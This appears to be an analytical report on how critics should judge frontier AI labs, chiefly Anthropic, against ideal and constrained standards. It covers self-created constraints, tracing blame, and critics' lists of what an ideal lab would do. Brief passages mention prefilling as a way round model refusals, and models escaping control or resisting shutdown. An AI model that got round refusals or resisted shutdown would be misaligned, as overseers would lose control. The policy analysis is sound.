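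Estlund also borrows the example of Professor Procrastinate, who ought to accept a book review and write it, but will never write it. Perhaps, then, he ought not to accept. Estlund argues that the professor would still have a duty to both accept and write the review. (He elsewhere warns of a "fallacy of approximation", the assumption that doing part of what an ideal requires is always an improvement.) Similarly, a lab that would break a safety commitment under pressure may be right not to make it, but a critic can still fault the lab for being unwilling to make the commitment and keep it.

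Critics still need to take care with their recommendations. Estlund says a proposal for new institutions is worthless if it ignores how people will actually behave. He is defending standards, and he and Demsetz would mostly agree about proposals.

### Five readings of one shortfall

The lab in the worked example scores 45 and could score 70, a shortfall of 25. Its rival scores 30. On Sen's view, a grader could conclude both that the lab should move to 70 and that anyone who has to choose between the lab and its rival should choose the lab.

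Simmons would not tell the lab to move to the option worth 70 until the grader had shown that this option is permissible and doesn't prevent the lab from reaching something better. If the option does prevent that, the lab might do better to accept a lower score for a while.

A grader who followed Rawls would start from 90, the score the lab could reach if everyone did their part. The lab is 45 points below that, and the grader would blame the lab for 25 of those points and rivals, investors and governments for the other 20.

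Valentini would choose the standard according to what the grade is for. Someone measuring how far the industry is from safety should grade against 90 or 100, and someone advising the lab should grade against 70. They would give the lab very different marks without disagreeing about the lab itself.

Estlund would say that a lab's stubbornness doesn't lower the standard it should be judged by. Even if everyone who knows the company correctly predicts that it will never choose an option worth more than 50, it could still choose the one worth 70, so the shortfall is still 25.

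## Constraints a lab created for itself

The constrained ideal's score of 70 depends on which constraints are counted, and the lab may have created some of them itself. Defenders often say that anyone else would have acted as the lab did under the same constraints. "The same constraints" could mean those that every AI company faces, such as the price of chips, or all those that this lab faces today, including the ones that result from its own past decisions.

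A *self-created constraint* is a limit that exists because of the lab's own earlier choices. Investors expect a return because the lab took their money. The lab has to meet a revenue target because it signed contracts for computing power that it couldn't otherwise pay for. Staff who joined for valuable shares will resent a decision that makes them worth less. Even competition can be partly the lab's doing, if its founders helped start the race or its releases push rivals to hurry.

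### The date problem

A grader has to pick a starting date to work out what a lab could have done. Every constraint the lab adopted before that date counts as fixed, and everything afterwards counts as a choice.

Suppose a lab is free on Monday to test a new model for four months. On Tuesday it signs a contract to deliver the model in two weeks, with a penalty for lateness that would bankrupt it. On Wednesday, two weeks of testing is the best it can do. A grader who looks only at the lab's choices from Wednesday onward will find nothing wrong, but one who starts from Monday will find a good deal wrong with signing the contract.

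Let B(t) be the best score the lab could have reached by the end of 2026 if it had chosen perfectly from date t onwards, with everything it did before t left as it was. Then, for a lab founded in 2021,

B(2021) ≥ B(2023) ≥ B(2026)

Any course open to the lab in 2026 was already open in 2021, because the lab could have chosen in 2021 to do what it did for the next five years and then take that course. Money widens a lab's options, but raising the money was one of the options it had in 2021.

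This example gives the lab that scores 45 a history roughly like Anthropic's. Anthropic started in 2021 with money from wealthy people who worried about AI risk. In 2023 it began pitching to investors outside that circle, with a plan to spend a billion dollars over 18 months on a model ten times more capable than any then available. The scores below are invented.

| Starting date | Already fixed | Best score | Shortfall |
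|---|---|---|---|
| 2021, founding | Other companies' models, money and plans | 85 | 40 |
| 2023, first large commercial funding | The lab's staff and its decision to train its own models | 78 | 33 |
| 2026 | Investors' expectations, computing contracts and the sales that pay for them | 70 | 25 |

An actor who cared only about safety might have chosen at its founding to stay small, live on donations and study models that other companies had trained. In 2023 it might have raised less money, or made investors agree in writing that it could delay any release. By 2026 it could do neither, but it could still test models for longer and sign smaller contracts.

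Of the 40 points, the lab lost 7 before 2023 and 8 between 2023 and 2026, and it could still have saved the other 25 in 2026. The Rawlsian grader blamed rivals, investors and governments for the 20 points between 70 and 90, but implicitly took the lab's position in 2026 as the starting point. The lab could have reached 85 in spite of everyone else, so it shares the blame for 15 of those 20 points.

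The right starting date depends on whether the purpose is advice or blame. Advice has to start from today, because a lab can't change how it raised money three years ago. Blame can go back further, but B(2021) is too harsh a standard for it, because the founders didn't know how everything would turn out, as a perfect chooser would.

### Tracing blame to an earlier choice

Philosophers who write about moral responsibility have a standard example of a self-created constraint. Dan gets drunk at a party, drives home and runs over a pedestrian because his reflexes are too slow. He can't avoid the accident when it happens, but he is still responsible. Fischer and Tognazzini (2009), in *The Truth about Tracing*, explain that his responsibility traces back to getting drunk, which he could have avoided. They add that Dan must also have been in a position to know that getting drunk might lead to something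 like this.

John Martin Fischer had earlier developed the idea with Mark Ravizza. According to Flummer's *In Defense of Tracing* (2016), they thought, partly because of such cases, that responsibility depends on a person's history as well as on the moment of action.

But people often can't foresee where a choice will lead. Vargas (2005), in *The Trouble with Tracing*, argues that many cases that seem to call for tracing fail the knowledge condition. In his best-known example, Jeff notices at 15 that rude boys seem to do better with girls, so he trains himself to be rude. It works, and he becomes a thoroughly unpleasant man without noticing. Years later, as a manager, he cruelly lays off some long-serving employees. Jeff seems responsible, but his character now seems to leave him little control, and no 15-year-old could have foreseen those layoffs. Vargas concludes that we must give up tracing,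 rethink the knowledge condition, or accept that people are responsible less often than we suppose.

Fischer and Tognazzini doubt that Jeff has lost control, since we normally assume that even a very rude person can rise above it. But their main reply is that, although he couldn't have foreseen firing those particular people on that particular day, he could have foreseen that becoming a jerk would lead him to treat some people badly, and they think this is enough. Vargas suggested changing the story so that the young Jeff thinks he is only becoming cool. They answer that he should still have expected his new habits to hurt people. I find their reply convincing for Jeff, but less so for someone whose choice gave no hint of the kind of harm that followed.

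Anyone in 2023 could have foreseen that a lab which owes investors a return would sometimes face pressure to release models early, though nobody could have foreseen that a lab would release a particular model three weeks early to meet a particular bill.

There is decent evidence that Anthropic's leaders foresaw the pressure from investors. Before they left OpenAI, they knew from their own research on scaling laws, which describe how models predictably improve with more data, computing power and size, that frontier models would keep getting more expensive. One of the group told the journalist Karen Hao that this put them "on a clock". In a later leaked memo about raising money in the Gulf, Amodei wrote that investors who might fund future rounds could gain "some soft power" over the company. He planned to hold firm if they asked for anything improper. That was a sensible plan, but it also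 shows he knew the risk, so he can't claim to be surprised if the pressure comes.

Flummer also reports the philosopher Matt King's rival view that tracing is unnecessary because recklessness or negligence at the earlier time explains everything. On this view, Dan's fault is getting drunk when he might drive. Similarly, a lab's fault would be the careless deal in 2023 rather than the rushed release that the deal made unavoidable. This view would help graders avoid counting the same 8 points against the lab twice.

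### Emergencies of one's own making

Criminal law limits the necessity defence for people who cause their own emergencies. The defence allows someone to break a law to prevent a greater harm. Under the Model Penal Code, a template for American state laws, someone who recklessly or negligently caused the emergency can't use the defence against a charge for which recklessness or negligence is enough. *Justification*, an encyclopedia entry, reproduces this provision, and the Hawaii State Legislature has enacted almost the same words.

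Suppose a man recklessly starts a fire that threatens several homes, then deliberately burns a neighbour's property to stop it spreading. The Code gives him a defence for the deliberate burning, because it prevented something worse. But prosecutors can still charge him with an offence of recklessness for starting the fire.

International law is stricter. Under the articles on state responsibility, a state that contributed to an emergency can't plead necessity. This would be a poor rule for AI labs. Almost every frontier developer has contributed something to the competition, so almost none could plead necessity, however small its part. A lab that got itself into a bad position and then behaved as well as it could would also get no credit. The Code's approach judges how a lab got into that position separately from what it did once there.

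The necessity defense also requires that the harm avoided be greater than the harm the law aims to prevent. A lab that pleads necessity for a rushed release therefore has to show that losing income would have done more harm than rushing.

### Professor Procrastinate

Labs can treat their own future choices as fixed facts too. A lab might say that it shouldn't promise to halt development at some danger point because it knows it would break the promise. Professor Procrastinate, whom Estlund borrowed for his argument about standards, has the same problem.

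The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) credits the original case to Holly Smith, who published it in 1978. A student asks Procrastinate to comment on a paper before a job talk. If she accepts and writes the comments, the student will get a first-rate job. If she declines, someone else will write mediocre comments and the student will get a second-rate job. If she accepts and writes nothing, the student will get no job. Procrastinate can write the comments, but if she accepts, she will freely keep putting them off.

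*Possibilists* think she should accept, because accepting is part of the best course of action open to her. *Actualists* think she should decline, because the outcome would actually be better if she declined than if she accepted.

Both views have ugly consequences. Possibilists have to say that Procrastinate should accept, even if her failure to write would be a catastrophe for the student. They usually reply that she also has a conditional duty to decline if she won't write. Actualists seem to let people escape duties by having bad characters. In an extreme case, a murderer will kill ten people tomorrow unless he kills one today, although he could easily kill nobody. Actualists have to say that he ought to kill one today.

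Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter, who made the case famous in 1986, accept both answers. In a passage that *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009) quotes, they hold that Procrastinate ought to say no, and also that he ought to say yes and then write. He can't do both, but he can avoid doing anything wrong by saying yes and writing, because the reason for saying no was that he wouldn't write. As *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009) explains, they separate how to value an option from which set of options to consider. Their view has the odd consequence that although Procrastinate ought to say yes and write, it doesn't follow that he ought to say yes.

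The philosopher Derek Baker, in *Knowing Yourself*, thinks each side succeeds in making the other look absurd, because ordinary morality is inconsistent about whether a person's own vices are part of the situation. In his example, a tennis player named Bob has just lost a match. A perfect agent would walk over and shake the winner's hand, but Bob is so angry that he will choose to punch the winner if he gets close. It seems clear that Bob should stay away, but it also seems wrong that a bad temper should justify his rudeness.

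Bob's case shows a weakness in the constrained ideal. An actor who cares only about safety isn't tempted to break a safety promise for money, so putting that actor in the lab's position removes one of the position's difficulties. The constrained ideal is a fair measure of how well the lab could behave, but it can be bad advice for a lab that won't change.

### A promise the lab expects to break

Suppose a strict promise is worth 80 if the lab keeps it and 40 if the lab breaks it, since regulators and staff will have relied on it. A modest promise, which the lab would certainly keep, is worth 60. If p is the chance that the lab keeps the strict promise, making it is better when

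80p + 40(1 − p) > 60

which means that p has to be above one half. A lab with a 30% chance of keeping the strict promise can expect only 52 from it, so an adviser should recommend the modest one.

However, the lab has some control over p. It could set money aside to cover a halt, or give an outside body the power to order one. If these measures raised p to 90% but took 5 points off the strict promise's value, the promise would be worth 76 − 5 = 71, which is more than 60. An early version of Anthropic's RSP included a commitment to manage the company's finances so that it could afford a pause, though later versions dropped it.

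Smith eventually suggested that what an agent can do later, in the sense that matters, is what she would do later if she wanted to now. A lab that relies on its future willpower may not be able to keep its promise in this sense, but one that has already handed over the decision probably can. So a lab that predicts its own failure has a good reason not to make a bare promise, and an even better reason to bind itself.

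### The founders' record

A critic on LessWrong set out the historical case against Anthropic's founders, calling them "moderate accelerationists". At OpenAI, Amodei co-led the team that built GPT-2 and GPT-3, the forerunners of ChatGPT. According to Hao's book, he argued for scaling up as fast as possible without immediately releasing the results, while some colleagues wanted to scale more gradually. In January 2020, he and three other future founders of Anthropic published their work on scaling laws, which gave competitors a reason to build bigger models. OpenAI opened GPT-3 to customers that June, and researchers at Google, DeepMind and Meta took notice.

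The evidence that these things happened is strong, since much of it is in published papers. An Anthropic employee who joined in 2021 replied that many of the critic's factual claims were wrong and that Hao is unreliable about the company, but had no time to go into detail. This reply is a reason to be careful with Hao's account of private arguments, but it doesn't weaken the evidence from the papers.

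The evidence about effects is much weaker. The critic guesses that OpenAI's existence brought forward a product like ChatGPT by at least a few years, and that Amodei's circle removed most of the obstacles. The founders reasoned at the time that somebody else would soon scale up anyway. Hao reports that Google's leaders and Chinese investors held back until ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, which counts against that reasoning. But the same reporting suggests that the decisive step was ChatGPT's release, which helps the founders because they had left OpenAI well over a year earlier. Anthropic had trained its own model, Claude, by the spring of 2022, and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. This restraint is the best evidence in the founders' favour, since they may have given up the lead in an enormous market.

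Another defence was that slow progress would let spare computing power build up, and AI would later advance in a more dangerous jump. Paul Christiano, who worked on safety at OpenAI, thinks in hindsight that this effect was large. The critic answers that buying more chips also leads manufacturers to make more of them. Both mechanisms are plausible, but neither side offers a measurement, so this defence is largely inconclusive.

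Jaan Tallinn, one of Anthropic's first investors, responded to the critic. He said it was fair to criticise someone worried about AI for investing in it, at least if investors should choose as though setting a policy for everyone who reasons as they do. But he argued that well-known AI founders raise money easily, so venture capitalists would probably have funded Anthropic from the start if he had refused. He also gives money to AI safety, and has more to give when his investments do well. He admitted that investing signalled approval, which gave him pause, and that backers like him may have helped the company recruit.

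Tallinn's claim about the money is fairly credible because he knows the funding round firsthand and venture capitalists did fund other companies that split off from OpenAI. But he has a financial interest, and nobody can check what would have happened. His claim that the world would not obviously be better if he had refused is only a judgement. He also recalled that the founders seemed not to want investors' profit motive to play a big part in their early strategy. If he is right, they understood in 2021 that their choice of investors would limit what they could do later.

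### Early assurances about the frontier

Several people came away from conversations with Amodei believing that Anthropic would not push the frontier of AI capabilities. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and another early investor, understood the company to have committed not to "meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch". The writer Gwern Branwen, who spoke to Amodei in October 2022, understood that Anthropic would train models at or beyond the frontier for research, but release only second-best ones and wait for a competitor to move first.

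In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus and announced that it beat its peers on most common benchmarks. Some people saw this as a broken promise. Others pointed out that a newer version of OpenAI's GPT-4 had scored higher than Opus on every test for which both had results. However, someone who asked Anthropic reports that the company said it believed Claude 3 was noticeably beyond the state of the art, and denied having any policy against releasing models well beyond it.

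Anthropic's defenders have a reasonable case about the promise. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic employee, said in March 2024 that before joining he had never got the impression that the company wouldn't advance the state of the art. Other employees said holding back was a priority at the time, not a commitment. Nobody has produced a written promise. In a leaked 2023 pitch to investors, the company even predicted that whoever had the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up". Branwen noted that a company could gain such a lead without releasing its best model, so the pitch doesn't strictly contradict what he heard.

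Two well-informed people separately reported that Amodei left people with this impression, which is good evidence that he did, but the evidence that he made a binding promise is weak. Even if he made no promise, it is fair to criticize the company because there is little sign that it tried to correct the impression while it was useful for attracting money and staff. If Anthropic's leaders thought in 2022 that they could do their safety research while releasing second-best models, then the need to sell a leading model was not a fixed constraint on the work, and they would have to explain what changed before counting it as one now.

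### When a constraint excuses

A constraint *excuses* a lab if it rules out the safer option and the lab isn't at fault for it. The lab isn't at fault if the constraint came from outside, if nobody could reasonably have foreseen that kind of constraint, or if accepting it was the best choice for safety given what the lab knew at the time. The boom after ChatGPT is largely an excuse for Anthropic, but less of one for founders who had helped make ChatGPT possible.

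A constraint *mitigates* a lab's blame without removing it if the lab carelessly created the constraint, could have foreseen the kind of trouble it would bring, and now can't remove it without doing more harm. The lab is to blame for the earlier choice, though not for taking the best option left. Pressure from Anthropic's investors is a constraint of this kind unless the "race to the top" argument justified taking their money.

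A constraint neither excuses a lab's conduct nor mitigates the blame for it if the lab could still remove it and the losses would be worth accepting. The same is true if the constraint is only the lab's own preference. A lab can't defend skipping tests by citing a revenue target that its board can lower. It also can't keep citing old commitments while it makes similar new ones, because each renewal is a new choice. Anthropic's $500 billion of computing deals may one day mitigate the blame for a hasty release if the company can't get out of them by then, but they can't excuse the decision to sign them.

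## What critics' descriptions of an ideal lab specify

So far this report has said little about the ideal lab except that it scores 70, tests its models for longer than the real lab does, and signs smaller contracts. Several critics have described it in more detail, and their requirements range from steps a company could take this week to steps no company could take.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), described a project fit to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly any intellectual work a person can. Eli Tyre, who writes on LessWrong, listed what a lab would have to do for him to endorse it. A LessWrong commenter summed up "the ideal version of Anthropic" in four lines. Zach Stein-Perlman, who monitors labs' safety practices, sent Anthropic a list of requests, and one of its employees replied. A good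 way to sort through these proposals is the four-step test for complaints about labs: what is the alternative, who could carry it out, what are its drawbacks, and is it better than what the lab did?

### Six dimensions and four grades

The oldest description is Yudkowsky's *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*. He wrote it informally in November 2017, after he had been complaining that "there is no good guy group in AGI" and an AI researcher asked him what a good one would look like. MIRI's staff wanted to release it for years but never produced a revision they liked. In May 2022 Rob Bensinger of MIRI published the draft almost unedited, with Yudkowsky's agreement.

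Yudkowsky used four grades for projects, token, improving, adequate and excellent, because the researcher had asked for more detail. He prefers to call projects either adequate or inadequate. Token performance often means only that a project avoids something absurd. For security, it means that "Random people are not allowed to wander through the building." Improving means real progress that still isn't enough.

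| Dimension | Token | Adequate |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy command | Nobody in control opposes the very idea of aligning AI | Everyone in charge, including the whole board, understands how hard and dangerous alignment is |
| Closure | Some people may keep their ideas secret | Everyone agrees with secrecy, and staff see only what they need |
| Operational security | Strangers can't walk in | A major government couldn't steal the work unnoticed without unusual effort |
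| Common good commitment | Leaders don't openly hope to be dictators | Leaders want a good long-run future for everyone, and put avoiding disaster first |
| Alignment mindset | Some leaders vaguely see that AI won't automatically obey them | A proven expert in alignment leads the technical work and nearly always gets their way |
| Resources | Enough money and talent to attract more | A two-year lead over everyone else |

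Alignment here means getting an AI to pursue the goals its developers intend. For the adequate grades, Yudkowsky wants technical leaders who can erase the disks if the board suddenly tries to publish the AI, and a board that wouldn't object to this. He also wants guards with security clearances in a server room that has no connection to the outside world.

He defines excellent performance for only three dimensions (command, security and resources), and he thinks trying to reach it could easily make things worse in all three. Military-grade security, for example, would probably mean involving a military.

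Yudkowsky's thresholds are strict because he expects a period of at least a year in which a project has an AGI that it can't yet use safely, even for the limited job of stopping others from building a dangerous one. He thinks that during that period, anyone with a copy of the code could remove the safety measures, run it at full power and destroy the world. Leaked ideas would be almost as bad, because he thinks a competitor could use them to build an unsafe AGI with a tenth of the labour. If he is right, a lab that merely encrypts its files is far from ready. Someone who expects AGI to arrive more gradually, or to be easier to control, has no particular reason to accept the same thresholds.

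Yudkowsky also thinks that projects sink to the lower standard when they join together. If a secretive project merges with an open one, the secretive part becomes a silo inside an open organisation, so

combined grade = min(grade of A, grade of B)

He says similar remarks apply to the other dimensions. This is plausible for security, since a thief needs only one weak point, but it can't be true of resources, since two projects together have more money and researchers than either has alone.

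Yudkowsky admits that alignment mindset is the hardest dimension to turn into instructions. People who lack it can't recognise who has it, so he expects almost any new project to get this wrong. In 2017 he thought success would essentially depend on trusting him or his MIRI colleague Nate Soares, though he didn't rule out a project under Paul Christiano. A company could in principle have hired one of them, but outsiders could hardly check whether a lab had the right mindset without asking the same three people. His suggestion that labs recruit brilliant young computer security researchers is more useful, because any lab could try it.

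When the document came out, Bensinger said that no existing project was anywhere near adequate on every dimension. A LessWrong moderator praised it but noted that Yudkowsky often wishes for something and then warns that trying to get it would do harm. The moderator wanted to know which approaches were tractable in the world as it is, much the same question Demsetz had for Arrow.

Some of the more mundane items are quite practical to work on. One commenter proposed testing whether staff keep secrets by promising an employee in one section a bonus if he can get someone in another section to tell him something confidential, then seeing whether that section reports him. Another pointed out that no such test would prevent researchers from quitting and taking what they know to a competitor.

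### A lead that only one project can have

Yudkowsky counts a project's resources as adequate if it can get things done two years before anyone else and competitors couldn't obviously catch up by trying. The purpose of the lead is to give the project time for safety work. Suppose that T(i) is the date, in years, on which project i would reach AGI. Then i has a two-year lead if, for every other project k,

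T(k) − T(i) ≥ 2

If k also had a two-year lead, T(i) − T(k) would have to be at least 2 as well. Adding the two inequalities gives 0 ≥ 4, which is impossible. So at most one lab can be two years ahead of all the others, although every lab could have guards and a sensible board at the same time.

A lab can gain a lead by working faster, by joining with its competitors, or by persuading them to slow down or publish less. In 2017 Yudkowsky thought DeepMind was the obvious candidate for such a lead, and that anyone else would have to pull ahead of it, merge with it, or persuade its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, to keep more research private. Pulling ahead is the option most likely to make other labs hurry.

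For his excellent grade, he goes further and describes a single "Good Project" that most researchers join and nobody sensible competes with. Beyond that he adds a grade he labels "unrealistic", a global project with an extra ten years or more to get alignment right. He doesn't treat this as an available option, and he tells readers not to try to create it because they would only create a worse competitor.

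*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) contains more recent proposals for a single large project. One is a team, separate from the people who manage the risks, that estimates the probability of catastrophe at each stage of development. Any company could set up such a team. But the proposals also include a geopolitics division with plans for responding to military threats, and a programme to develop ways of verifying international agreements, perhaps through controls built into chips. A company could do some of the research for these, but only governments could make the agreements or deal with military threats.

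### What a lab would have to do to win Tyre's endorsement

Tyre is more sympathetic to companies. In *Some thoughts on what would make me endorse an AGI lab*, he says he has been feeling more positive about "the idea of Anthropic", as distinct from the actual company. He largely believes the arguments that AI could be catastrophic, but he doesn't think they are strong enough evidence to persuade the world to agree to a moratorium, so he wants better evidence about how AI systems behave.

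His example is that models from almost every lab nearly always answer "octopus" when asked for their favourite animal in one word. He thinks researchers should be able to find out where in training this comes from, and then trace lying or resistance to being shut down in the same way. That requires training models repeatedly with small variations, which takes the staff and equipment of a company that trains models, possibly a frontier lab.

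Tyre would endorse a lab that did the following:

- prepared seriously for a pause, and told the public and its own staff that one would probably be necessary;
- left the decision to pause to competent people with no equity in the company;
- repeatedly published its leaders' current, non-binding views on how to recognise dangerous capabilities;
- had a reputation for honesty and for keeping its commitments;
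- had a good record of releasing models safely, and admitted and corrected its mistakes;
- could realistically stop other companies and countries from stealing its research or its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model;
- consistently showed good judgement.

He added the last two after publishing the list.

The public message is the most unusual condition. Executives would have to say in most interviews, and in nearly all their testimony to governments, that superintelligence might destroy the world and that nobody confidently knows how to build it safely. They would add that every company must stop frontier development if superintelligence is close and nobody has confidently worked out how to make it safe. The company would tell new employees that it plans to pause one day and that their shares might then lose most of their value.

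A company that wants to stay in business can evidently give some of these warnings. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, Anthropic warned in a report on June 4, 2026 that the next breakthrough, perhaps two years away, could produce a model that escapes human control entirely. It urged its rivals to help build an international system of arms control for AI. Tyre wants a lab to repeat the same warning until it becomes part of the brand, which is much more than one report. Still, after that report, a lab would find it hard to argue that business pressures prevent it from giving such warnings at all.

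The rule about equity is sensible too, because the people who decide on pauses would be less likely to pause if they owned shares. This outweighs the argument for requiring them to own shares, which is that everyone would take their decision more seriously if it cost them money. The main difficulty is probably recruitment, since many of the people who understand frontier models well enough to judge them have worked for a lab and been paid partly in shares.

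If a lab puts its commitments in writing, outsiders can check whether it keeps them. For example, a critique summarised in *What could be more topical on the EAF* accuses Anthropic of quietly removing several commitments from its Responsible Scaling Policy, including one to define the next safety level before training models at the current one. Anyone can check this by comparing the published versions.

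When a reader asked Tyre to score the big labs against his list, another guessed that they would all fail every condition, though Anthropic might argue for partial credit. Tyre replied that he gives no partial credit, because the list is the minimum a company must do for running a frontier lab to be morally acceptable at all. He argued that somebody who steals a million dollars instead of a billion is still a criminal. He thought the labs plausibly met only the condition about safe releases. In his view Anthropic and Google DeepMind met it and xAI, OpenAI and Meta definitely didn't, though he admitted he hadn't followed this very closely.

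Tyre invites readers to show that any of his conditions is impossible or too burdensome, which makes it hard to accuse him of utopianism. Much of the discussion was about adding conditions. One reader wanted a pausing lab to devote more than half of its computing power to safety work and move more than half of its capabilities researchers there. The reader also thought the lab should already spend more than 10% on safety as the pause approached, because jumping from 2% to 50% would be chaotic.

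Another reader objected that this was asking too much. The reader argued that when a pause begins, a frontier lab's staff will have ready-made deals that could make them extremely rich if they carry on, and years of habit inclining them to do so. This makes the lab a poor place for unbiased safety research. Tyre found the argument plausible and was open to the idea that such a lab's only job should be to prepare itself and the world for a pause. He also agreed that a company could keep selling applications of its existing models during a pause in frontier development, which would make the pause much less costly.

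### The promise Tyre leaves out

Tyre does not ask a lab to promise that it would stop now if all the other leading developers agreed to stop. This is surprising, because it seems like the easiest promise for a lab to make. The lab wouldn't have to do anything until the others agreed, and then it could stop without falling behind them.

Tyre thinks the right place to stop is a matter of judgement, since scientists would learn from further scaling and people would benefit from better models in the meantime. He doesn't want to restrict a company that has met all his other conditions. These reasons have little to do with competition. On Estlund's account, each lab would have to stop once the others did, but only if they all ought to stop, and Tyre isn't sure they should yet.

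That objection is fair against a promise to stop now, but weaker against a promise to stop together at a later point that the labs define in advance. Tyre comes close to asking for the latter, because he wants the company to persuade as many other labs as it can to sign a statement that a pause will be imperative if superintelligence is near and still unsafe. He guesses that talking about the eventual pause often enough will be about as effective as a promise. He may be too optimistic, since a rival deciding whether to stop needs to know what the other labs will do, and a company's brand is a vague guide to that.

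### An ideal Anthropic that might not exist

Evan Hubinger works on alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, and part of his team's job is to look for mistakes the company may be making on safety. In *evhub's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, he asked what Anthropic should be doing differently. He said people were welcome to tell the company to shut down, but he had heard that suggestion before and wouldn't find it very useful.

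One commenter replied that an ideal Anthropic would make substantial progress on technical safety, use its voice to make people take AI risk more seriously, support safety regulation, and avoid substantially speeding up the AI arms race. The commenter thought Anthropic had actually made a little progress on technical safety and done the opposite of the other three.

The commenter's advice on research was "Do better alignment research, idk this is hard", which is honest but doesn't name an alternative. The suggestions about communication and regulation were much more specific. The commenter said that Anthropic's leaders appear to believe the chance of an existential catastrophe is above 10% and should talk as if they believed it, and that the company should support good bills such as California's SB 1047.

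The last suggestion was not to push the frontier of capabilities. The commenter conceded that this basically means telling Anthropic to "stop making money and therefore stop existing", and offered a softer version in which the company makes each advance only after substantial progress on the other three suggestions. Nobody could apply the softer version, reasonable as it sounds, without knowing how much safety research justifies a given advance in capabilities.

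Another commenter thought the concession was unnecessary, because Anthropic could deliberately stay a little behind its competitors and put more effort into making its products pleasant to use. A model that was, say, 25% worse might not be much less profitable. If the company couldn't survive that way, its closure would probably be good, because slowing the race would reduce the danger more than losing its research would increase it. The commenter thought it less than 50% likely that Anthropic has to race in order to do alignment research, and said the company should be extremely sure before acting as if it does.

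The 25% is a guess, but Anthropic could check it better than anyone because it knows how its sales changed whenever a rival had the stronger model. The idea isn't outlandish. If Amodei did tell Branwen in 2022 that Anthropic would release only second-best models, he presumably thought then that a company could survive by selling them.

However, the race to the top depends on influence as well as profit. A lab that lagged slightly might cover its costs and still have fewer imitators, so critics who suggest lagging also need to address the possible loss of influence.

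In the same thread, *evhub's Shortform*, a commenter asked Anthropic to plan for having to stop scaling. The plan, much of it public, would cover who decides on a pause, what happens to the company's operations and how it pays its bills. Investors currently fund AI companies because they expect huge profits later, which makes a long pause very hard to finance. The commenter proposed building up income from products that have little to do with catastrophic risk. This is a good answer to the worry about the company ceasing to exist, though the commenter didn't estimate how much income such products could bring in.

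### Requests to a real company

Stein-Perlman's *Asks for Anthropic*, from 2024, is a less grand list. He called Anthropic the best frontier lab on safety and said he was writing to it because it was the most likely to listen. A list for any other lab would contain most of the same requests and many more. (A couple of days later he added that publishing the list had been a poor use of everyone's attention.)

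He asked Anthropic to let outside testers, such as the evaluation group METR and the British and American AI safety institutes, examine its models before release and publish what they found. He wanted it to release everyone from agreements not to criticise the company, and to say whether its policy of not meaningfully advancing the frontier with a public launch was still in force. He also asked it to start paying people who find flaws in its models, which it has since done.

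Critics also asked to see the agreement behind Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees own no shares in the company and choose some of its directors. The Trust is the nearest thing Anthropic has to the decision-makers Tyre wants. But Stein-Perlman complained that the company had published too little to show that the Trust is effective, and a commenter in Hubinger's thread wanted Anthropic to remove any provisions that let shareholders take away the Trust's power.

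Stein-Perlman himself called one of his requests unrealistic. RAND, a research organisation, has defined five levels of security for model weights. The fourth should stop most operations by the best state hackers, and Stein-Perlman thought Anthropic should ideally reach it once its models reached the third level on the company's own scale of danger. He added that smaller improvements would be good too. Because he gave both the ideal and the realistic version, readers can easily see which one he was recommending.

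Zac Hatfield-Dodds, an Anthropic employee, replied that many of the requests couldn't be implemented. He was most convincing about outside testing. There were no official auditors or audit standards for AI safety at the time, so the company would have had to decide which of perhaps dozens of organisations to work with, whether their security was good enough for special access to its models, and who could say what about the results. These obstacles were real, and an outsider might not have thought of them, but they weren't insurmountable. As Stein-Perlman pointed out, Anthropic had already given the British institute some access to Claude 3.5 Sonnet before releasing it.

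Hatfield-Dodds was less convincing when he said that asking for more of something isn't very useful, because Anthropic has usually thought about it and concluded that the current amount is the best tradeoff available. This may be true, but a careless company would say the same, and outsiders can't tell the difference without knowing which tradeoffs Anthropic considered. One commenter complained that people kept answering criticism of the company by saying that it would look better if the critic knew what went on behind the scenes. Hatfield-Dodds did explain that employees say so little because public comments take work. He runs his past several colleagues to avoid revealing secrets or misleading anyone, and he finds the process exhausting. Critics tend to forget this burden, but the company could reduce it by officially publishing more of its reasoning.

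Some suggestions in Hubinger's thread show how much easier it is to settle a narrow proposal. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, suggested recording everything that happens inside Anthropic and publishing it ten years later, but warned that the idea was untested. Somebody replied that American courts could probably obtain the recordings in a lawsuit long before then. That risk doesn't rule out the idea, but its supporters would have to address it.

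An OpenAI employee proposed that Anthropic stop offering prefilling, a feature that lets customers write the opening words of a model's answer and that people can use to get round the model's refusals. OpenAI had disabled it even though customers liked it, and the employee feared that other companies would give up on the precaution if some kept offering the feature. An Anthropic employee later answered that the company allows prefilling partly because it believes its filters work against this trick as well. In a few sentences, they covered the alternative, who could carry it out, its downside and whether it would improve safety.

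### Where the ideals conflict

No lab could satisfy all these critics, because they want incompatible things. Yudkowsky wants a project two years ahead of everyone else, while one commenter wants Anthropic to stay slightly behind. A critic who switches between these standards can find fault with a lab in any position.

Yudkowsky's call for much more secrecy is largely compatible with Stein-Perlman's call for Anthropic to publish more, because they are mostly talking about different information. Yudkowsky wants to hide code, designs and ideas that would help somebody else build AGI. Stein-Perlman mainly wants to know how the company assesses risks, how good its security is and who has power over it. He was neutral about whether labs should publish how much computing power they use to train each model, which many of his peers wanted and Hatfield-Dodds firmly opposed. Tyre also lets a lab keep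 trade secrets, provided that what it does say is honest. A lab could therefore largely satisfy all of them on secrecy by publishing how it makes decisions while keeping the technical details of its models private.

### Which items are utopian

The table lists the main items. "Depends on rivals" means that the lab can't succeed, or can't do much good, unless its rivals cooperate or fail in some way.

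| Item | Can one firm do it? | Can outsiders check it? | Is a cost stated? | Depends on rivals? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky: two-year lead | One firm at most | Roughly | No | Yes |
| Yudkowsky: alignment mindset | Only with very rare people | Hardly | No | No |
| Yudkowsky and Tyre: security against governments | Perhaps | Partly | No | No |
| Tyre: public message about a pause | Yes | Yes | Partly, the fall in share value | No |
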